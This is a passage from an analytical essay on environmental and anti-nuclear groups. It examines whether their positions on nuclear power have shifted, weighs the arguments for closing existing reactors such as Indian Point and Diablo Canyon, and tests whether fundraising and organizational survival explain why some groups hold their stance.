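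The doctors' and peace groups have not changed position either. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group founded in 1961, titled its fact sheet on nuclear power *Dirty, Dangerous and Expensive*. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War resolved in 2010 to seek a worldwide ban on uranium mining, which would eventually leave most reactors without fuel. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament lists closing the nuclear power industry among its aims. All three groups started from a fear of nuclear weapons, and safer reactors don't reduce that fear.

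Friends of the Earth is a federation, and its national groups differ on nuclear power. The American group, which David Brower founded, still goes to court to close running plants. In 2013 the group for England, Wales and Northern Ireland paid the Tyndall Centre, a climate research institute, to review the evidence for and against nuclear power. The reviewers found that nuclear power harms health less than coal and gas do, and about as much as renewables do. They also found that Britain had no safe store for its nuclear waste, and that the higher estimates of nuclear costs were the believable ones.

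In its 2015 position paper, Friends of the Earth reported these findings and kept its opposition to new plants. But it would oppose extending the lives of existing reactors only if doing so raised significant safety concerns or crowded out renewable power. It also promised to revisit its position if offshore wind or energy storage did not develop as expected, which an outsider can check.

The review drew criticism from Jonathon Porritt, a former director of the group, who wanted it to fight new reactors and not merely disapprove of them. In *Friends of the Earth must come out fighting on nuclear!*, he complained in 2015 that the national organization had not actively campaigned against nuclear power for a long time. He also called its support for research into thorium reactors, a proposed type that might leave less dangerous waste, "plain daft". The group had expressed that support in January.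 By July its policy was that it did not oppose the research but would probably never need the results. Whether or not Porritt caused the change, the episode shows that a group can keep its official position while quietly ceasing to act on it, and that somebody may object.

The Union of Concerned Scientists describes itself as neither for nor against nuclear power, though its experts spent decades testifying against the industry. Its report *The Nuclear Power Dilemma* (2018) found that more than a third of American plants were unprofitable or due to close. Closing these plants early could raise the power sector's carbon emissions by 4 to 6 percent over the years to 2035, because gas and coal would replace much of their output. The report recommended a price on carbon, or else temporary support for plants with good safety records. The group remained critical of the industry. ExchangeMonitor's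 *‘There is no nuclear renaissance going on,’ environmental groups say* (2026) reports that the group's physicist Edwin Lyman called federal licensing "corrupted" at a meeting and said that many new reactor designs could be less safe than existing ones.

Two other large American groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, have made deals over existing plants. The Environmental Defense Fund argued in the late 1970s that California could do without new coal and nuclear plants if its utilities invested in efficiency, but by 2005 its president was saying that nuclear power deserved another look. Both groups supported the 2016 Illinois law that subsidized two nuclear plants. The Natural Resources Defense Council also helped negotiate the closure of Diablo Canyon that year, so it judges plants one at a time.

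The Finnish Greens changed their position the most. They left the national government in 2002 and again in 2014 because it had approved new reactors. At their party conference in May 2022, they adopted a programme in which they called nuclear power sustainable, supported longer licences for existing reactors and asked for quicker approval of small reactors.

| Organization | Outcome | Date and document | Reactors already running |
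|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace | Unchanged | 2022 statement of its case, updated in 2026 | Phase out |
| Friends of the Earth (US) | Unchanged | 2023 lawsuit over Diablo Canyon | Close |
| Friends of the Earth International | Unchanged | 2026 COP31 statement, signed by its Asia Pacific region | Phase out |
| Physicians for Social Responsibility | Unchanged | Fact sheet, *Dirty, Dangerous and Expensive* | Phase out |
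| International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War | Unchanged | 2010 resolution on uranium mining | Phase out |
| Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament | Unchanged | Statement of aims | Close |
| Friends of the Earth (England, Wales and Northern Ireland) | Exceptions | 2015 position paper | Keep if safe and not crowding out renewables |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Exceptions | 2018 report on plant closures | Support if safe and unprofitable |
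| Natural Resources Defense Council | Exceptions | 2016 Illinois law and Diablo Canyon agreement | Depends on the plant |
| Environmental Defense Fund | Exceptions | 2016 Illinois law | Keep some open |
| Finnish Greens | Reversal | 2022 party programme | Extend licences |
| Green Party of England and Wales | Reversal | 2026 conference motion | Left to elected representatives |

Premise 3 is true of half the organizations in the table. Four more have adjusted their position on existing plants, where the evidence about coal and gas matters most. Two have reversed their position, and both are political parties rather than campaign groups.

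Individuals have changed their minds more readily than the groups they belonged to. *U-turn for nuclear opponents*, from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports that four prominent British environmentalists came out in favour of nuclear power together in a newspaper article. One was Stephen Tindale, who had run Greenpeace in Britain.

### The Green Party vote of October 2026

The Green Party of England and Wales had promised for years that "nuclear power, coal and incineration of waste will be phased out". *Anti-Zionist and pro-nuclear* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that members had repeatedly voted down attempts to change this policy, often by huge margins. At its autumn 2026 conference in Brighton, the party passed a motion from a group called Greens for Nuclear to end its blanket opposition to nuclear power. By then it had five members of parliament and more than 200,000 members.

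The new text keeps offshore wind, onshore wind and rooftop solar as the main sources of electricity. It lists nuclear fission, tidal power and solar farms among the other sources that the party considers low-carbon. The party now plans to phase out only generators that conflict with its climate and environmental goals, such as fossil fuels. World Nuclear News' *Green Party drops nuclear phase-out policy* (2026) reports that the motion also deleted a promise to ban all shipments of nuclear fuel immediately. The vote made this party policy, but the party can still leave it out of its next election manifesto.

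Carla Denyer, the Green Party's energy spokesperson and a former renewable energy engineer, said that dropping the party's opposition to nuclear power "does not commit the party to backing new nuclear". She said that as energy secretary she would keep existing plants running, because much of a plant's carbon footprint comes from building it, and would consider new ones "very carefully". In 2023 she had said that nuclear power was "not going to help us out in this climate emergency". The party's leader, Zack Polanski, had compared investing in new reactors to "creating a fax machine", according to *Green party drops longstanding opposition to nuclear power* (2026), a Guardian article reposted by nuclear-news. Eugene McCarthy, a co-founder of Greens for Nuclear, said that Polanski could continue to express that view.

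The party now judges reactors case by case instead of ruling them out in advance. Its representatives can support extending one plant's life and reject another plant because of its cost. McCarthy conceded that renewables are cheaper and quicker to build, but argued that the climate crisis is too urgent to exclude any option because of the Chernobyl accident in the 1980s.

Some of the supporters' other evidence was weaker. Their briefing paper admitted that wind and solar cost less per unit than nuclear power but called this irrelevant, because the British market pays every generator the price of the most expensive one running. An unconvinced reviewer quotes this passage in nuclear-news' *UK's Green Party goes nuclear* (2026). This is a bad argument for new reactors because the government guaranteed Hinkley Point C a fixed price for 35 years, so customers will pay for its high costs whatever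 the market price is.

Andrew Stirling, a professor who has advised the government on energy, called the motion "completely irrational". The energy researcher David Toke wrote in *Disastrous motion at Green Party Conference* that the party had abandoned its roots in opposing the spread of nuclear weapons when that danger was at its peak in the Middle East. Opposition to nuclear weapons was one of the party's founding principles, but the motion's supporters argued mostly about carbon.

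Later that month, 39 campaigners and academics published an open letter against the change. The signatories included Mike Childs, head of science, policy and research at Friends of the Earth; Doug Parr, Greenpeace UK's chief scientist; and Porritt, a former co-chair of the party. They wrote that nuclear power was "just too slow, too hazardous, and too costly", and that long construction times mean burning fossil fuels for longer. They also warned of military attacks, cyberattacks using AI, and damage from a changing climate, according to nuclear-news' *Climate scientists and campaigners round on English Greens over nuclear U-turn* (2026), a summary of a report in The National.

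The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Slow and costly construction is a reason not to build new reactors, but Denyer had not promised to build any. Her one firm preference was to keep existing plants running, which Childs's organization had accepted, with conditions, in 2015. They still disagreed about whether a party should judge each new reactor separately or reject them all.

That dispute soon moved to Wales, where the party is organized separately but belongs to the larger one. Shipton (2026), in *'Keep Wales nuclear free' pleads activist*, reports that a leading activist wanted the Welsh party to keep opposing nuclear projects. An emergency motion for its annual meeting in November would have committed it to campaign against all new nuclear development in Wales. Its proposers used the new policy to justify this. They argued that all of Wales could count as a single case,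 and that the party should oppose every nuclear plant because no Green government had put the party's criteria for judging energy projects into practice.

Greens For Nuclear's *Emergency Blogpost For Welsh Emergency Motion* (2026) replies that on this reasoning the party would have to oppose every kind of power station until it won an election. That seems right. The motion shows how people who dislike a new rule can use its wording to bring back the old one. The author, who is 24, also says that opponents of nuclear power in the party all seem to be retirees, but this is an activist's impression of the other side and therefore poor evidence.

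### The case that opponents make now

In November 2026, 100 groups issued a joint statement against nuclear power at COP31, the United Nations climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. They asked governments to end public subsidies and climate finance for reactors, and to abandon a pledge that more than 20 countries made in 2023 to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The list of signatories in Friends of the Earth Japan's *Nuclear Power Is Not a Climate Solution; Instead, It Is a Problem!* (2026) includes several Friends of the Earth groups and a regional branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, but not Greenpeace. About a quarter of the groups are Japanese, and many exist only to oppose nuclear power, often at a particular site. A group from Bataan, in the Philippines, drafted the statement. The government finished a reactor there in the 1980s but never switched it on.

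Cost is now usually one of the opponents' main arguments. Greenpeace's *6 reasons why nuclear energy is not the way* (2022) cites estimates of $112 to $189 per megawatt-hour for new nuclear power, $36 to $44 for solar and $29 to $56 for onshore wind. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, argues that money spent on a reactor therefore displaces less fossil fuel than the same money spent on wind farms. This is sound as long as additional wind and solar power is useful, but the argument weakens on a grid that already has plenty of both, because another solar panel mostly produces power at noon, when there is already too much, and storing that power for winter is expensive.

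Opponents also say that reactors take too long to build. Greenpeace puts the average construction time since 2009 at just under ten years. Esther Yu, a South Korean campaigner who spoke in support of the COP31 statement, noted that her country approved a small reactor design in 2012 and that nobody has built one. The groups have good grounds to doubt the pledge to triple world capacity from today's 413 gigawatts, because it would take about 40 new gigawatts a year through the 2030s and 2040s, several times the recent rate.

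Greenpeace's claim that nuclear power "delivers too little to matter" is less convincing. The group says that doubling capacity by 2050 would cut emissions by only about 4 percent and would require 37 large new reactors a year. Even if all of today's roughly 440 reactors closed by then, replacing them and adding another 440 would take about 31 a year. Like most single measures, one that cuts emissions by 4 percent can't solve climate change alone.

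Friends of the Earth said in its 2015 paper that a new British programme would increase the radioactivity of the country's stored waste by around 265 percent. Campaigners at COP31 also objected to the damage from uranium mining. Rachita Gupta, of the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice, said that companies were pushing much of this energy onto Indigenous land (Chibundu 2026, *COP31*). The link to weapons is a serious objection to exporting nuclear technology to countries that have no nuclear weapons. It is a weaker objection to building another reactor in Britain, which has had them since 1952, though a new reactor may set an example.

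The war in Ukraine has strengthened the argument that nuclear plants are dangerous if attacked, because damage to a reactor, unlike damage to a wind farm, could threaten neighboring provinces. Hot weather is a smaller problem than campaigners suggest. French reactors cut their output when rivers run warm, but the operator says this has reduced annual production by about 0.3 percent on average since 2000.

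### When the reasons change and the conclusion does not

Friends of the Earth's *Nuclear Power and the Energy Review* (November 2005) listed waste, terrorism and weapons as the main risks of new British reactors. In September 2014 a BBC presenter asked Craig Bennett, the group's campaigns director, why it opposed new reactors. He said they took too long to build, cost too much and distorted the electricity grid. The presenter sounded surprised and asked about radiation, and Bennett mentioned waste but not accidents.

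Roger Harrabin, the BBC's environment analyst, said Friends of the Earth had made a huge shift on nuclear power, in The Guardian's *Friends of the Earth's shift on nuclear should be celebrated, not denied* (2014). The group's director denied it, saying "We remain firmly opposed" in Friends of the Earth's *Radio 4 report on nuclear power* (2014). Bennett later told Harrabin that "perhaps in the past our opposition to nuclear was gut instinct", and that the group did not want to close the existing industry right away. Tindale, who had campaigned for Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace, recalled that Friends of the Earth used to demand immediate closure on safety grounds.

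A critic will suspect that these groups are finding reasons for a conclusion they already hold. If a group opposed reactors because they might melt down, evidence that meltdowns were less of a danger than it thought should have weakened its opposition. If it finds a new reason whenever an old one fails and never changes its conclusion, it probably doesn't hold that conclusion for the reasons it gives.

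Tom Burke, another former head of Friends of the Earth, answered that the group had always had several arguments and had stressed different ones at different times. A group with several good reasons for its position need not change it when it loses one. The history partly supports him. Lovins, the group's representative in Britain in the 1970s, argued in 1976 that efficiency and small renewable sources were a better investment than large power stations. In April 2011, three weeks after the Fukushima accident, safety would have been the easy argument, but the Green Party's *The unacceptable risk of nuclear power* (2011) began with the claim that reactors would not cut carbon quickly enough.

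The facts about cost also changed. In the decade or so before Greenpeace wrote its page, the cost of electricity from large solar farms fell by 88 percent and from wind by 69 percent, while the cost from new reactors rose by 23 percent. A group that started to stress cost in 2014 was responding to a real change. But the same defence does not work for 1995, when solar power was far too expensive to replace a reactor and the realistic alternatives were coal and gas. Even when Gordon Brown was prime minister, from 2007 to 2010, Greenpeace's plan for Britain's electricity supply still included "using fossil fuels more efficiently".

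Critics also complain that campaigners helped make reactors expensive and now object to the expense. Greenpeace USA comes close to admitting this when it says that public opposition makes heavy regulation necessary, and that regulation leads to delays and cost overruns. The complaint is stronger for American plants of the 1970s than for recent ones, and a government deciding what to build next must pay the cost regardless of who caused it.

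None of this shows whether cost actually motivates the groups, because they would be expected to oppose an expensive new reactor under either explanation. The two explanations lead to different predictions about reactors that already exist.

### Closing a reactor that already works

Closing an old reactor doesn't recover the money spent building it. The only cost that still matters is the cost of running it, about $30 per megawatt-hour for an average American plant, and construction time no longer matters. A group that opposes nuclear power because it is slow to build and expensive should therefore have little objection to existing plants, at least while fossil fuels would replace them.

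Lovins's argument about spending money well can even favour the reactor. The table shows what $1 million buys, assuming typical costs of $150 per megawatt-hour for new nuclear power and $40 for solar, and that each megawatt-hour replaces one from gas, avoiding 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| What the money pays for | Cost per megawatt-hour | Electricity | Carbon dioxide avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
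| New reactor | $150 | 6,700 megawatt-hours | 2,700 tonnes |
| Running an average existing reactor | $30 | 33,000 megawatt-hours | 13,000 tonnes |
| Running Diablo Canyon for five more years | $90 | 11,000 megawatt-hours | 4,400 tonnes |
| New solar farm, without storage | $40 | 25,000 megawatt-hours | 10,000 tonnes |

The figure for Diablo Canyon comes from its owner's estimate that producing about 92 terawatt-hours would cost about $8.3 billion. It is high because it includes repairs, preparations for running the plant longer, and fees to the company. Cost is therefore a weak argument for closing most existing plants, but opponents of the Diablo Canyon extension could honestly object to it on those grounds.

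Indian Point, on the Hudson River about 25 miles north of New York City, is a cleaner test. Its two reactors produced about 16 terawatt-hours a year. Riverkeeper, a group that protects the river, had fought the plant for years, partly because its cooling system killed huge numbers of young fish. In January 2017 Riverkeeper, the state and the owner agreed to close it. The owner gave low natural gas prices as one reason. That year, Riverkeeper and the Natural Resources Defense Council published a consultants' study that found efficiency and renewables could replace the plant's power without raising emissions.

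Indian Point's reactors closed in April 2020 and April 2021, and three new or enlarged gas plants with a combined capacity of about 1,800 megawatts made up most of the missing capacity. The share of electricity from fossil fuels in and around New York City rose from about 70 percent in 2019 to about 90 percent in 2021. If gas replaced all of Indian Point's output, it added more than 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A line to bring hydroelectric power from Quebec was not due to open until 2026.

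World Nuclear News' *Mothers for Nuclear urge understanding of nuclear as safe, clean energy* quotes two campaigners who say that fossil fuels "almost always" replace a closed reactor. At least one of them worked at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, so they had an interest in making this claim, but it held in New York and mostly held in Germany in the years after 2011.

Opponents could still defend the closure on safety grounds. More than 17 million people live within 50 miles of Indian Point, and evacuating them would be close to impossible. At the European rate cited earlier of 2.8 deaths per terawatt-hour, replacing the plant with gas would cause about 45 deaths a year. At the historical rate of one melted reactor per 4,000 reactor-years, two reactors have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a meltdown each year. If a meltdown killed 40,000 people, as the larger estimates for Chernobyl suggest, the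 expected toll would be 20 deaths a year. A meltdown would have to kill about 90,000 people for the reactors to be as deadly as gas. This comparison is pessimistic about the reactors, since Indian Point had containment buildings and Chernobyl did not. But American gas plants are probably cleaner than the European average, and the calculation leaves out both climate change and the loss of a great city. A cautious person could prefer to close the plant for safety, but the time and money it took to build would not be a reason to close it.

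In June 2016 Pacific Gas and Electric agreed with Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a smaller environmental group and the unions to close California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant when its licences ran out in 2024 and 2025. They wanted to close it partly because a reactor that runs at full power all day leaves less room for solar power at noon, a reason unrelated to safety. They promised to replace the plant with sources that emit no carbon, but the first two rounds of replacement in the plan came to about 4 terawatt-hours a year, against the plant's 18. The state regulator approved the closure in 2018 and left the replacement for later. The legislature then required that closing the plant not increase emissions.

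California had already lost a nuclear plant without warning when San Onofre stopped running in 2012. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman found that gas plants filled most of the gap, adding about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first year.

By 2022 the replacements were running late, and the state had suffered rolling blackouts during a heatwave in 2020. A study by researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that keeping Diablo Canyon open until 2035 would cut the power sector's emissions by more than 10 percent from 2017 levels. In September 2022 the legislature voted by a large margin to let the plant run until 2030 and to lend the company up to $1.4 billion. Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council opposed the extension, arguing that it would be expensive, distract the state from clean energy and break the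 agreement. Friends of the Earth sued in 2023 to enforce the agreement, and lost.

Their opposition in 2016 looks well reasoned, since they gave the state eight years to prepare and wanted no extra emissions. Their opposition in 2022 looks less so. The groups could point out that the regulator had already ordered a great deal of new clean power, but California still burned gas every day, and every megawatt-hour from the plant could replace some of it, even after the new solar farms and batteries arrived.

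The Union of Concerned Scientists passes this test, since it opposes weak regulation and unproven designs but would support paying to keep a safe old plant open. The British Friends of the Earth also passes, at least in its stated position. The Natural Resources Defense Council accepted reactors in Illinois and rejected them in California and New York, as one would expect of a group that looks at each case, though it was too optimistic about what would replace the reactors it rejected. Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth US do worse, because the arguments they now stress can't justify closing existing plants.

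Their other arguments add little support. Running a reactor for twenty more years adds to the waste, but the country has to store nuclear waste anyway, and an American power reactor doesn't give any new government the means to build a bomb. The remaining argument, the danger of an accident, might justify closing Diablo Canyon, which is near an earthquake fault. But Greenpeace wants to close every reactor in the country, including those far from any fault or large city, and its case for that still depends on the claim about safety that the evidence has weakened most.

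## Fundraising as an explanation

Premise 4 is that anti-nuclear groups kept their position because of their funding and identity. The funding part of the claim is that donors pay a group to oppose reactors, so it can't afford to stop. Sociologists have studied this kind of behaviour in political parties, charities and government offices for more than a century, and their work only partly supports the critics.

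### How survival can become the goal

*Political Parties* (Michels 1966, first published in 1911) studied the German Social Democrats, then the most powerful socialist party in the world. A party of that size cannot settle everything in mass meetings, so its members delegate the work. The work takes skill, so the delegates become permanent, paid officials. The party trained some of them at a school in Berlin. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual work.

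A party official who would otherwise return to a factory has a strong reason to keep the party going. According to Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, Michels thought these officials put the party's survival ahead of what its members wanted, until the party became an end in itself. Michels later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, even though their principles required them to.

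This is goal displacement, in which an organization's survival, or its habitual means, replaces its original purpose. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, concentrated on habitual means. An office trains its staff to follow rules because the rules usually serve its purpose. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even where they defeat the purpose. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of residence. Similarly, a campaign group's lawyers who have become good at contesting reactor licences over twenty years may carry on after it has stopped helping the environment.

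Merton also warned that it would be "much too facile" to attribute such resistance to vested interests, because officials also take pride in their craft. The socialists Michels studied protected their organization by becoming more moderate, whereas critics accuse anti-nuclear groups of protecting theirs by refusing to do so. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, told him that leaders can also be more radical than their members. Drochon adds that the German party's ordinary members may simply have wanted moderation. A group's wish to survive can therefore lead it to harden or soften its position, depending on whose support it needs.

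The sociologist David Sills studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity that was about to lose its purpose. Founded in 1938, it raised money through its March of Dimes to treat polio and fund research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In 1955 a large trial showed that the vaccine worked. In *The Volunteers* (1957), Sills reported that many local volunteers valued the foundation for more than its fight against polio, and he expected it to find another cause. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis.

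People often cite this case to show that organizations never close down, and the foundation did want to survive. It did so by taking up a new cause, without denying that the vaccine worked or continuing to warn parents about polio to bring in money. An anti-nuclear group could do the same, but it would have a harder time explaining itself than the polio charity, which could tell its donors that they had won. Accepting reactors might require the group to tell its donors that it had been wrong.

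In *Political Organizations* (1973), the political scientist James Q. Wilson divided what supporters get from an organization into material benefits, the company of other people, and the satisfaction of serving a cause. A trade union can change its position on foreign policy and keep its members, because it still bargains over their wages. A national campaign group offers most of its donors little except the cause, so changing its position would take away their main reason to give.

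*Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) argued that money and staff affect whether a movement grows or shrinks, challenging the assumption that this depends only on people's grievances. It described professional organizations with full-time leaders, few active members, and income from sympathizers who never meet one another. Such donors come and go, so the group has to keep advertising. *Social Movement Industries* (Zald and McCarthy, 1980) looked at how groups in the same movement compete and cooperate. Competition gives a group another reason not to soften its position, since rivals can appeal to its disappointed donors.

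### What direct mail rewards

The best-known study of such donors concerns Friends of the Earth in Britain. *The Protest Business?* (1997), by the political scientists Grant Jordan and William Maloney, surveyed the group's supporters and those of Amnesty International's British section, and examined how the two groups recruited.

Jordan and Maloney found that most supporters did little beyond sending money. The supporters were better educated and more middle-class than the public, few had joined to be active in politics, and many soon left. The staff made policy and chose what supporters heard about it, so a supporter who disagreed could do little except stop paying. Jordan and Maloney also argued that the groups created much of the demand for membership themselves, through advertisements and letters.

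Both groups also had local volunteers, who gave time as well as money. Other research on British environmental groups suggests that local campaigners ask surprisingly little of the national offices and don't generally feel ignored. The survey did not follow supporters through a change of policy, so it shows that leaving was their main source of influence, but not that they would have left over nuclear power.

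A group that depends on fundraising letters might favour alarm, as some invented but realistic numbers show. Suppose it writes to 100,000 strangers at 50 cents a letter. If 1 percent of them reply with $30, the group raises $30,000 and loses $20,000 on the mailing. If a more frightening letter persuades 2 percent to reply, it raises $60,000 and makes $10,000. A letter explaining that reactors are safer than coal plants would give readers little reason to donate. The fundraisers therefore have a strong incentive to test several letters and keep the one that raises the most, and they can do so without lying or even thinking about whether reactors are dangerous.

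Suppose the group has 100,000 supporters who each give $30 a year, and 30 percent of them leave every year. Recruiting a new supporter costs $50 in letters and brings in a first gift of $30, for a net cost of $20, so replacing the 30,000 who leave costs $600,000 a year. If the group announces that it now accepts nuclear power and another 10,000 people leave, replacing them costs a further $200,000. That is about 7 percent of the group's $3 million income, a painful loss that it could survive.

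The high turnover also makes it easier for the group to change its position. After three years only about a third of the original supporters remain. If the group stops mentioning reactors and recruits with letters about bees or plastic, most of its donors will soon be people who never gave money to fight nuclear power. This fits Porritt's complaint that Friends of the Earth had stopped campaigning on the issue long before it softened its written policy. Direct mail may therefore discourage groups from announcing a new position more than it stops them from adopting one.

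### Money from oil and gas

Another version of the funding argument concerns a few rich donors with something to gain. Robert O. Anderson, who built the oil company Atlantic Richfield, helped pay to found Friends of the Earth. RPMA Networks' *Founded for oil money by a nuclear opponent* puts his gift at $80,000 in 1969. Adams (2013), in *Robert O. Anderson*, puts it at $200,000 in 1970, a figure from F. William Engdahl's book on oil politics. Both writers favour nuclear power, and neither cites a record of the payment.

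Adams, a former naval engineer, suspects that Anderson, the founder of Atlantic Richfield, wanted to protect the value of his oil, but the evidence he quotes is about a different Robert Anderson. It comes from a history of the industry, in which a Robert Anderson went to Saudi Arabia for President Eisenhower in 1956 and warned the king that nuclear energy might make oil worthless. That envoy was Robert B. Anderson, a Texan who became Treasury secretary the next year.

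The rest of the evidence fits the theory badly. Brower had opposed the Diablo Canyon reactors since 1966, so he did not need to be paid to change his mind. Adams himself quotes an obituary that says Anderson favoured nuclear power, though he doubts that Anderson meant it. Anderson also gave to many causes, and his company put $3 million towards a museum building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arco founder led firm into major civic philanthropy*.

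The new group also caused trouble for the oil industry, so if Anderson funded it as a front for the industry, it did not act as one. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Friends of the Earth* (1994) reports that it soon won an injunction against a plan to bury the Alaska oil pipeline, which was meant to carry the oil that Atlantic Richfield had helped to discover. A guide to the group's papers in the Online Archive of California also lists campaigns on Arctic drilling, offshore drilling and oil spills.

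The Sierra Club later took a far larger sum from the gas industry. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed in February 2012 that the club had accepted more than $25 million between 2007 and 2010 for its campaign against coal. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, head of the drilling company Chesapeake Energy. *Sierra Club Took $26M In Donations From Natural Gas Giant* (Shrestha, 2012) puts the total at more than $26 million. The club kept the source secret. In 2009 its director, Carl Pope, travelled with McClendon to promote gas as an alternative to coal.

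A gas company gains when a reactor closes, but these gifts cannot explain why the club first opposed new reactors or why it still does. The club adopted that policy in 1974, 33 years before the first gift, and readopted it in 2024, 14 years after the last. The money may have discouraged the club from reviewing the policy in between.

The way the donations ended also counts against a purely financial explanation. Michael Brune became director in 2010 and persuaded the board to refuse a further $30 million, which he described as a quarter of a year's budget. Judging by that figure, the earlier gifts had supplied about 5 percent of the club's budget in the years it received them. In Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, Brune writes that scientists and local chapters were warning the club about drilling at the time. In September 2010 the board still considered gas a "flawed but necessary transition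 fuel". By February 2012 Brune wanted to "leapfrog over gas whenever possible".

So the club gave up a great deal of money and then changed its position on a major fuel within two years. A critic could reply that its view of gas hardened only after the gas money stopped, as one would expect if the money had mattered. Brune said the gifts came with no strings attached but damaged the club's reputation anyway. Chapter volunteers had pushed for the change on gas, and they were later the main obstacle to a change on nuclear power.

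Donors sometimes attach conditions. David Gelbaum, an investor, gave the club's foundation $100 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that publishes critical profiles. In 2004 he told the Los Angeles Times that he had warned Pope in the 1990s that he would never give the club a dollar if it came out against immigration. The club adopted a neutral position on immigration in 1996, and its members voted to keep it in 1998. No similar demand about nuclear power is publicly known.

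### The figure of $3.3 billion

The largest figure in this debate comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative organization that investigates left-leaning charities. Its *Combined Annual Revenue of Nuclear Energy Opponents Is $3.3 Billion* added up the yearly income of American non-profits that had taken a position against nuclear power. The center raised the total to $3.4 billion in January 2026, in *Anti-nuclear advocates raking in $9.3 million per day*.

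This is the groups' income for all their work, and the centre does not estimate how much of it they spend on opposing reactors. It identified many of the groups from open letters. The California Teachers Association, with an income of well over $200 million, is on the list because it signed a 2021 letter asking President Biden, among other things, to phase out nuclear energy. Oxfam America is on the list because of a 2022 letter about fossil fuel projects. The passage of that letter quoted in Capital Research Center's *The opposition to emissions-free nuclear power* mentions nuclear power once, at the end of a list of "false solutions" that includes hydrogen and gas from factory farms.

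The total has risen partly because the centre keeps finding more letters. It was $2.3 billion at first, in 2023, and passed $2.5 billion when the centre found the 2021 letter. It later rose from $2.8 billion to $3.3 billion in two weeks, when the centre added 45 groups it had missed.

The 25 richest groups account for $2.8 billion of the latest total, and none of them exists mainly to oppose nuclear power. The centre calls eight of them "fellow travelers", meaning that energy is not their main concern. Those eight have a combined income of about $790 million. The total also includes $500 million for the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, although both supported the Illinois nuclear subsidies. Together, these ten groups make up 38 percent of the latest total.

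The centre is open about adding up the groups' whole revenue, which matters because a rich organization can lend its lobbyists and famous name to any cause it takes up. But readers easily mistake the total for a budget for anti-nuclear work. Bryce wrote in *The Anti-Nuclear Industry Is A $2.3B-Per-Year Racket* that the "anti-nuclear industry" was spending $2.3 billion a year, which nobody had shown. The centre still uses the total as evidence of the groups' power, most recently in *Enemies of Energy* (Braun, 2026).

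Groups that work only on nuclear issues are tiny by comparison. The two best known in the United States are the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, founded in 1978, and Beyond Nuclear, founded in 2007. Each has a handful of staff and probably raises about $1 million a year or less. Even fifty groups of that size would together raise less than 2 percent of $3.4 billion.

### What the funding explanation predicts

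If funding drives persistence, single-issue groups should be the most rigid, because they have no other cause to raise money for. These groups are rigid, as this explanation predicts. Common Dreams' *Beyond Nuclear* describes the group's aim as educating the public about the need to abandon both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, so accepting reactors would contradict its aim and its name. Sortir du nucléaire is in the same position.

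This supports the fundraising explanation less than it seems to. People who join a group called Beyond Nuclear already oppose reactors, and those who change their minds presumably leave, so the group would keep its position even if nobody were paid. Greenpeace, Physicians for Social Responsibility and the American Friends of the Earth work on many other issues, and they haven't changed their positions either.

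The explanation also implies that large groups for which nuclear power is a minor issue should change position easily, because little of their income depends on it. The four large groups below provide a rough test. The revenue figures come from the Capital Research Center.

| Group | Yearly revenue | Position on running reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Defense Fund | $299 million | Keep some open |
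| Natural Resources Defense Council | $204 million | Depends on the plant |
| Sierra Club | $169 million | Close, with rare exceptions |
| Greenpeace | $39 million | Phase out |

The two richest groups have changed their positions and the other two have not, but four groups are too few to establish a pattern. The Sierra Club is hard to explain by fundraising. According to InfluenceWatch, its foundation gave out $54 million in 2015, including $26 million for the campaign against coal. Opposition to nuclear power can have brought in only a small part of the club's money, yet the club's nuclear policy has barely changed in fifty years.

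One reason may be that a board has little income to gain, as well as little to lose, from changing its policy on a minor fundraising theme. Most donors to a coal campaign don't care what the club thinks about reactors, but some of its most committed volunteers care a great deal, such as the chapter delegates who asked for a harder line in 2023. A board that wants to avoid conflict will leave the old policy alone. This is organizational maintenance in Wilson's sense, but the board is protecting volunteers' goodwill rather than its income.

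The club was also short of money when it readopted the policy in May 2024. It had announced layoffs in 2023 because of a $40 million shortfall, and it might well have wanted to avoid annoying its remaining supporters. But the board did not mention money in its resolution, and the club had held the same position in its richest years.

The most direct test of this explanation is whether groups lose income when they soften their position on nuclear power, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of any group's income before and after such a change. American charities file public tax returns, so a researcher could start with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which published a report on unprofitable nuclear plants in 2018. The researcher would need income data for several years before and after the change, the same data for similar groups that had not changed, and ideally a survey of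 the supporters who left.

Without such a comparison, the raw totals could easily mislead. Donations to American environmental groups jumped after Donald Trump won the November 2016 election, and Illinois passed its nuclear subsidies a few weeks later. Anyone who looked only at the accounts of the groups that supported the Illinois law might conclude that accepting reactors helps fundraising.

Large donors, at least, don't seem to have punished groups for softening their stance on nuclear power. Between 2020 and 2023 the MacArthur and Moore foundations both gave money to the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, according to the Capital Research Center. A group that relies on foundation grants may therefore be freer to change its position than one that relies mostly on small gifts, as Greenpeace does. But the British Friends of the Earth also depends heavily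 on small gifts, and it softened its position. Leaders may also keep a policy because they fear that changing it would ruin their group, even if donors would hardly notice the change.

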